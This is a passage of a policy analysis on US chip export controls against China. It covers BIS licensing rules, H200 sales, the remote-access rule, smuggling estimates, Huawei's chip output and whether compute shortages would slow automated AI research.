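That month its head of economics proposed a different obstacle in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). Two research teams may make the same discovery, so unless ways of dividing up research improve quickly, adding AI researchers might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. If so, the chips used to run a millionth AI researcher would add very little, and a rival would lose very little by doing without them.

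Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would continue with no growth in human staff or chips. By their rough calculation, this would require each extra point on the Epoch index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. That is below the 15% required, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated.

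The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Some estimates are as high as ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range that METR's survey respondents gave for the value of their work, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect the gain from each new point to keep rising. Their calculation makes it unlikely that AI research was already self-sustaining without new chips, but it provides little evidence about 2027.

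*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates two ways AI research can speed itself up: automated researchers can become cheaper to run, and they can become able to do tasks that only humans could do before. By design, the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether chip controls would work.

### What this means for chip controls

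If chips are a tight constraint, export controls become more powerful as research becomes more automated. In the worked example with s at 0.5, the loss from halving compute rises from 33% to 48%, and the restricted country can't make up for it by running more AI researchers. The same constraint would apply to the country imposing the controls. Its own research could not accelerate out of control without many new chips, so it would have less reason to fear an intelligence explosion and could slow one by limiting chips at home.

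If labour is a good substitute for compute, a country with fewer chips would start more slowly but could still accelerate. Better algorithms would let its remaining chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the algorithms again. Scher similarly argues that an international halt to AI development would have to restrict research as well as chips. Chip controls might still be worth having, because when progress is accelerating, a delay of a few months could leave the slower country far behind. But a government couldn't count on them to keep a rival from reaching the same abilities later.

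The restricted country may also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from published research, or from the behaviour of its rivals' models, which ideas are worth trying. It should then be able to use more of its compute for final training runs. The evidence is weak, because MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. Such copying would help a country keep up despite a shortage, but it wouldn't help it take the lead.

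On present evidence, a serious shortage of chips would very likely slow automated research, because both the experiments and the AI researchers need them. It is much less clear whether a shortage would prevent that research from accelerating. That depends on the value of s, which nobody knows, so there is no basis for saying confidently that controls would stop a rival's loop or that they would make no difference to it.

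### Why a fixed limit on chips weakens over time

Even a shortage that works today has less effect each year, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Other estimates they collect include yearly factors of 3 for the first and largest stage of training, and 3.5 and 10 for the whole training process.

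If training efficiency triples each year, a country with a tenth of the leading country's chips could train a model as good as the leading country's current best in about two years. The one-tenth figure is illustrative, not an estimate of China's position. It would take one year if efficiency grew tenfold annually, and nearly six if it grew 1.5 times annually, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. By then, the leading country would have the same or better methods and would have trained better models. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a limit intended to keep a country below a fixed level of ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack, but don't by themselves close the gap between the two countries.

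Efficiency gains also let AI researchers run on less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of work that AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of those chips grew 2.6 times. The same computing power could therefore support nearly twice as many agents as a year before.

A country with a fixed stock of chips might not keep up this rate of improvement. Efficiency tripled each year while research staff and computing capacity were also roughly tripling, and some of the gain presumably came from having more of both. Epoch AI expects AI progress to slow if compute grows more slowly, partly because companies will find it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. So a shortage of chips probably reduces the efficiency gains that would make up for it, unless the country can get new methods from abroad.

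If efficiency did keep tripling every year, a government would have to cut a rival's chips by two thirds annually to hold the rival below a fixed level of ability. Export controls can stop new chips from arriving, but they can't remove the ones already in the rival's data centres.

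## What do the chip export rules restrict, and how have they changed?

A country can get computing power for AI by buying advanced chips, making them, or renting them in someone else's data centre. BIS began restricting China's chip purchases and chipmaking in October 2022, but did not clearly restrict renting until November 2026. Between those dates, it wrote a worldwide licensing system, dropped it before enforcing it, and then created a way to sell chips to China that far exceed the 2022 limit.

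### Which chips need a licence

The controls began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Under that rule, a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and also had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance was the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling. A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

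Nvidia's H200 came out after that rule and has since been at the centre of the dispute over sales to China. It performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its processing performance is 990 × 16, or about 15,840, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia advertises about twice as many operations, but that figure assumes a shortcut for data containing many zeros, which BIS doesn't count. The H200's links to other chips carry 900 gigabytes per second.

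A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by slowing down the links. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so both chips then needed a licence. BIS kept the 4,800 threshold and renamed the measure total processing performance, or TPP.

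It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The H200 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 19.5. If Nvidia split the design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,980, but the density would still be 19.5 and each chip would still need a licence. The October 2023 thresholds, some of which the trade publication Export Compliance Daily sets out, put data-centre chips into two groups:

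| TPP | Performance density | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Most powerful |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Most powerful |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Less powerful, but still controlled |
| 1,600 or more (but under 4,800) | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Less powerful, but still controlled |

BIS added the lower group because those chips were still useful for training AI with military applications.

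BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required exporters to get licences for many more countries, and for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS would normally refuse applications for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and normally approve the rest.

Rules that covered only exports from the United States would apply to few of these chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS therefore also claims authority over chips that companies make abroad with certain American technology or software. It can require a licence for such a chip even if the chip never enters the United States.

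BIS justified the rules in 2022 by saying that China was using advanced computing to improve military decisions, test the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its own citizens. In 2023 it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design and use such weapons. BIS did not mention AI speeding up AI research in either explanation.

### The machines that make chips

China could get around limits on buying chips by making its own, so the 2022 rule required licences for chipmaking equipment too. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips, even if they didn't know what the chips were for. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made the final use too hard to trace.

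A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more chipmaking machines. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), factories use the added machines almost exclusively to make logic chips (the kind that do calculations) that have three-dimensional transistors or belong to the "16/14 nanometre" generation or a later one. All leading AI chips fall within that range.

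The United States can't control chipmaking equipment alone. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that 41% of the equipment's value comes from the United States, 24% from Europe and 24% from Japan. Two of the five largest suppliers are foreign: ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If American companies alone had stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could have bought more from foreign suppliers. American officials therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China, extended its controls to some of the next-best models that September.

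BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the agency's authority to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, much as earlier rules had done for chips. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the new licensing requirement because both had similar rules. But the US, Dutch and Japanese lists of controlled equipment still differ, and Chinese factories can keep using the machines they already own, which the suppliers' engineers maintain.

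### The rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on how much the US government trusted the buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists an exception for 18 allies and partners, one for small amounts of computing power, and special authorisations for approved data-centre operators. The administration argued that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance.

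The rule also covered trained models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a new control on the weights of "closed" models, those whose developers have not published the weights. The control applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An American company could have needed a licence to copy such a model to a data centre abroad, even if every chip there was legal. Sastry and colleagues had pointed out that the valuable thing after training is a file, a weakness of chip rules that this control addressed. The control would have stopped applying to a model if anyone published its weights.

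Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, so the control on model weights was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, though BIS was not enforcing it.

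The withdrawal left exporters unsure for a year whether they needed a licence to supply, for example, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 ban on supplying Chinese-headquartered companies abroad into its own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some companies wondered whether the ban still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

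### Selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The announcement followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. Companies still needed a licence, but officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it.

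The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch data from its own memory, and it often limits how fast a model can answer. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, as does AMD's competing MI325X. Nvidia's flagship chips from the next generation, Blackwell, do not qualify.

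Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

Other conditions concern the Chinese user. Military and weapons programmes can't have the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer must screen its customers. A company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before it passes on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. A limited control on model weights thus remains as a licence condition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that such conditions will be hard for officials to check once the chips are in China.

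An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment before export. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country to qualify. They would presumably incur a 25% tariff on arrival, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

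BIS said the change was needed to keep America's technological lead, and that the conditions would prevent China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. Supporters hoped that Chinese companies would keep relying on American chips, though the Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that the policy was changing China's plans to replace them. The conditions do not limit AI research, so a Chinese developer with no military ties could use licensed H200s to run experiments, or to run AI systems that do the research themselves.

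Under the rule, BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s going to Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse it the same chips for Singapore.

By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Lau and colleagues report that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. As of May, the sellers had not delivered any of the chips. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, and it is unclear whether it delivered any before the halt.

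A sale needed China's permission as well as America's. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that Beijing can protect the market for its own chipmakers by approving imports selectively, or by allowing them only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips. The licensing figures show that approvals are a poor guide to how much computing power China received, but they don't show how much of the delay came from Beijing and how much from the American conditions.

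### Renting chips in other countries

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. The 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese customer time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips during these years. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, but Chinese companies had little need for smuggled chips if they could legally rent time on chips abroad.

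WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changed this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will consider each application on its merits. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts access through intermediaries and adds together data centres that are linked to share work. The rule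 also applies after delivery, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers needs permission to rent them later to a Chinese company above the threshold.

Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In three months at 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. So a Chinese company that stays below the threshold can't rent enough chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

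The threshold is much less restrictive for research. Many of the innovations that Scher discusses needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and an H100 has the same TPP as an H200. A company with 750 such chips could run more than ninety experiments of that size at once. It might also rent chips in several unconnected data centres, staying below the threshold in each. A large training run needs closely linked chips, but small experiments and many AI agents can run in separate places. The rule still allows BIS to require a licence whenever it sees an unacceptable risk.

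The other parts of the rule deal with smuggling and chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip manufactured abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and BIS has removed some of the ways they could show otherwise.

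Data centres also do not need a licence to rent out computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers, provided they file the required notice. Operators that were already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for a restricted firm.

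The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording already banned such rentals, which would make years of existing business illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and the agency's earlier advice makes them hard to accept. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The House passed that bill, but Congress has not enacted it.

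BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. The rule lists the threats as weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. Automated AI research is not on the list, and BIS did not give it as a main reason for the 2022, 2023 or January 2026 rules either. Algorithmic theft comes closest, since a company that steals a method can skip the research needed to find it. BIS also says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. That would limit how many automated researchers a Chinese company could run on rented chips, but BIS's stated concern is what the models could do for an army or an intelligence service.

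On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. This could help officials find large clusters, but would not show who was renting them.

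### Three bills in the defence package

The export rules are regulations, so they last only as long as the administration wants them to. The H200 decision showed how quickly a president can loosen them. Three bills in Congress would write parts of the rules into law. Their sponsors present the bills as national security measures to keep advanced chips and equipment from China, and they don't mention automated research in the reports of their arguments.

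Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American companies from selling chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The less advanced H200 would stay under the existing policy. The bill would also restrict remote access through overseas data centres, which could settle doubts about whether BIS has the authority to restrict renting. In November, Lau and colleagues had described a revised text that would permanently ban remote access and sales of the most advanced chips, so the length of the ban depends on which version reaches a vote.

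The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. A version from the summer would also require chip companies to report suspected misuse, according to American Action Forum. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report the processors' locations to American auditors. Nvidia's software weakens the industry's objection, though tracking a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

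The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give American officials a period to negotiate matching controls with allies, then direct the administration to apply American controls to foreign suppliers even without an agreement. The hardest dispute has been over maintenance, because ASML's machines need regular servicing and a ban on it could gradually put equipment already in Chinese factories out of use. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this part, so that suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has a lot to lose if the United States acts without its agreement.

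Congressional leaders plan to attach all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. The final text was still to come. The bills will become law only if both chambers pass the package and the president signs it. Eastland notes that the defence package has passed every year for the last half century.

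The White House had contributed the overseas data-centre provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed the three bills.

A year earlier, Congress had considered a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill.

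## How much have chip controls held back Chinese AI development?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. IFP, which wants tighter controls, estimates in an August 2026 report that the American advantage is 50 to 100 times in producing AI compute, about 10 times in access to it, and about eight months in what the models can do. It is fairly easy to trace the link between export controls and fewer chips, but much harder to trace the link between fewer chips and weaker models.

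### How many chips each country makes

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that American designers would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, which are Blackwell chips, in 2026. It forecast the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. These figures compare chips by peak processing performance, and it takes about five of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match one B300.

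IFP estimated the American total by inferring Nvidia's 2025 output from revenue and typical prices, assuming that the stock of Nvidia computing power would grow 2.3 times during 2026, and scaling up the result to include other designers, based on Nvidia's 63% share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. The Huawei range comes from two outside forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected manufacturing bottlenecks to reduce output to 62,000 B300-equivalents, while Bloomberg expected it to grow to 160,000.

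Huawei seems to have beaten both forecasts. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same number the company expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, so Huawei's 1.5 million may sound competitive, but the average Ascend has only about 0.6 times the processing performance of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents. By IFP's reckoning a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s, which allows a rough comparison:

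| Estimate for 2026 | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All American designers (IFP) | 26.1 million | 6.89 million |
| Nvidia alone (Epoch AI) | 23 million | about 6.1 million |
| Huawei (IFP) | about 230,000 to 610,000 | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| Huawei (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | about 230,000 |

Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. Including the other chip designers in both countries, with the shares IFP assumes, raises the American advantage to about 28 times. IFP's own 2025 figures give an advantage of about 41 times. Both estimates are below the 50 to 100 times in IFP's August report.

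Much of the difference depends on whether chips with foreign parts count as Chinese production. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 would be nearly 200-fold.

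The ratios also depend on how analysts rate the chips. In another study, IFP put the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips by their performance on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. But Huawei remains far behind Nvidia under any reasonable assumptions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still put its output at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

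### How China gets more chips than it makes

In a scenario from IFP's 2025 report, smuggling 4% of American-designed chips to China would cut the American lead in new computing power in 2026 from 31 times to about 11 times. The scenario assumes that China makes 167,000 B300-equivalents that year and that companies in the United States get three quarters of the American-designed chips before any smuggling. The smuggled chips would add about 276,000 B300-equivalents to China's supply, more than its own production.

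The 4% comes from an estimate for 2024, which IFP assumed would still hold in 2026. IFP's current tenfold figure also allows for other routes, but it is based on work that IFP had not published by August, so outsiders can't check it.

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. In one case, American prosecutors allege a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers.

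China has also bought many chips legally. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that China imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that the H200 sales had added nothing to China's supply by April, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the chips.

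Huawei also had parts made in foreign factories. IFP cites reports that through 2024 Huawei illicitly had TSMC produce 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Those dies were enough for about 290,000 B300-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

In August 2026, IFP reported that leading Chinese AI companies could still legally rent the most powerful American chips through cloud services. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

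### Why ten times the compute buys only months

IFP bases its eight-month figure on how long Chinese models have taken to catch up. An article on SemiWiki cites a similar average of seven months from Epoch AI.

A large lead in compute gives only a short lead in time, because both countries keep getting more chips and better algorithms. Suppose China always has a tenth of America's compute, and both countries' compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, as the world's recently did. Suppose also that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, a rate IFP considers possible. The size of model that China can train grows by a factor of 2.6 × 10, or 26, each year, so it reaches America's present level in log 10 ÷ log 26 years, or about eight and a half months. If efficiency only triples each year, the delay is about thirteen months. The delay was two years in the earlier example because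 that country's stock of chips did not grow.

Under the same assumptions, a hundredfold lead would only double the delay. This is consistent with IFP's view that raising the American advantage from 10 times to well over 100 times would add several months. The growth rates are uncertain, so the close match with eight months may be a coincidence.

National totals can also mislead because no company has all of its country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But Google, probably the best supplied American company, had only about 15%, and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. If China put two thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have about as many as a leading American company. China showed no sign of doing this in 2024, when DeepSeek had barely 1%.

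RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make much else. So comparing each country's best model probably understates the controls' effect. A Chinese company may train one excellent model but lack the chips to serve it widely, run many experiments or keep thousands of AI researchers working.

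### Kimi K3 and distillation

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it performed near the frontier and cost 40% less. A month later IFP called it the best Chinese model but still estimated the American lead at about eight months. Both comparisons covered only public models, and American companies had stronger ones they had not released.

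Part of K3's success comes from its efficient design. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists 896 "experts", sections of the network that specialise in different inputs. The model processes each piece of text with only 16 of them, plus two that it always uses, so most of the network is idle at any moment. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese developers rely on such methods largely because they are short of chips.

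The White House offered a different explanation. On 22 July its science director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, advanced Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). IFP's report goes further, saying the White House asserted that K3 itself was trained on GB300s. Chiacu of Reuters reported that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Schwartz of The Information reported that BIS was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips. If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence that the controls failed to keep advanced chips from Moonshot, and it is a poor example of what China can do without American hardware.

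Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. ASIS International reported that a White House memo in April had alleged that Chinese organisations were doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

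IFP says that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, which would nearly double it. It attributes the figure only to "a US industry estimate", which is hard to assess without knowing the method. American AI companies have a reason to estimate high, because they are the alleged victims and want the government to act. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many people doubt distillation can explain K3's abilities. Chan takes the distillation campaigns seriously but thinks they improve models only to a limited extent, and points to original work that Chinese developers have published.

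The seven months would also overlap with any effect of tighter chip controls. IFP explains that a small model learns less from a large model than another large model would, so a company short of chips gains less from distillation.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Feith reports similar complaints from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

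Huawei's leaders have been more optimistic. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That August, Huawei board member Tao Jingwen said that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the compute bottleneck, Geopolitechs reported.

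Chinese developers who want Beijing to allow more Nvidia imports have reason to stress the chip shortage, while Huawei has reason to play it down because it wants them to buy its own chips. Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence than these claims. They have smuggled in Nvidia chips and rented others abroad, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

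Money also limits Chinese AI companies, although DeepSeek's chief executive says otherwise. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones.

### Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a "failure" in 2025. According to Energy Daily, he said they had given Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster. His opinion alone is weak evidence because the controls cost Nvidia sales, but others who don't sell chips make the same argument.

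The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers and a larger market to sell to. American designers lose revenue they could spend on research. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41% of it in 2025.

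Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips won't remain a chokepoint because developers adapt to a shortage by making models more efficient, and it gives DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems. According to the AI Futures Project, the company bought many chips just before the controls took effect, and its real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than the $6 million first reported.

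Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) points out that Beijing's industrial plans have included chip self-sufficiency since 2015, while American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls. Chan agrees that the effort is decades old, but says American restrictions pushed it "into high gear". He is probably right that they added urgency, but it is much less clear that selling chips would now remove that urgency, since Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200 even after Washington approved the sales.

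More importantly, China can't make enough advanced chips however much it wants to, because it lacks the machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, doesn't have ASML's most advanced lithography equipment, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. In 2025, IFP cited estimates that only 5 to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips came out usable, compared with a likely 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei has since made the processor dies in its newest Ascend much smaller, probably to reduce the number of faulty ones, and that chip has only half the H100's performance. Even if Chinese HBM manufacturing expands eighteenfold by the end of 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would then make only 12 to 18% as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

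ITIF accepts this part of the case. It opposes broad bans on selling chips but supports the controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." A ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers, but equipment controls limit how many of them it can serve.

But the limit on equipment has gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions. American Affairs (2026) argues that China's own equipment makers are rising fast and will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade. Chan reports that SMIC is testing China's first domestic immersion lithography machine, the type one step below ASML's best. He also reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype of the most advanced type, though commercial use is probably years away.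 Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030, and Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover much of the equipment this would require.

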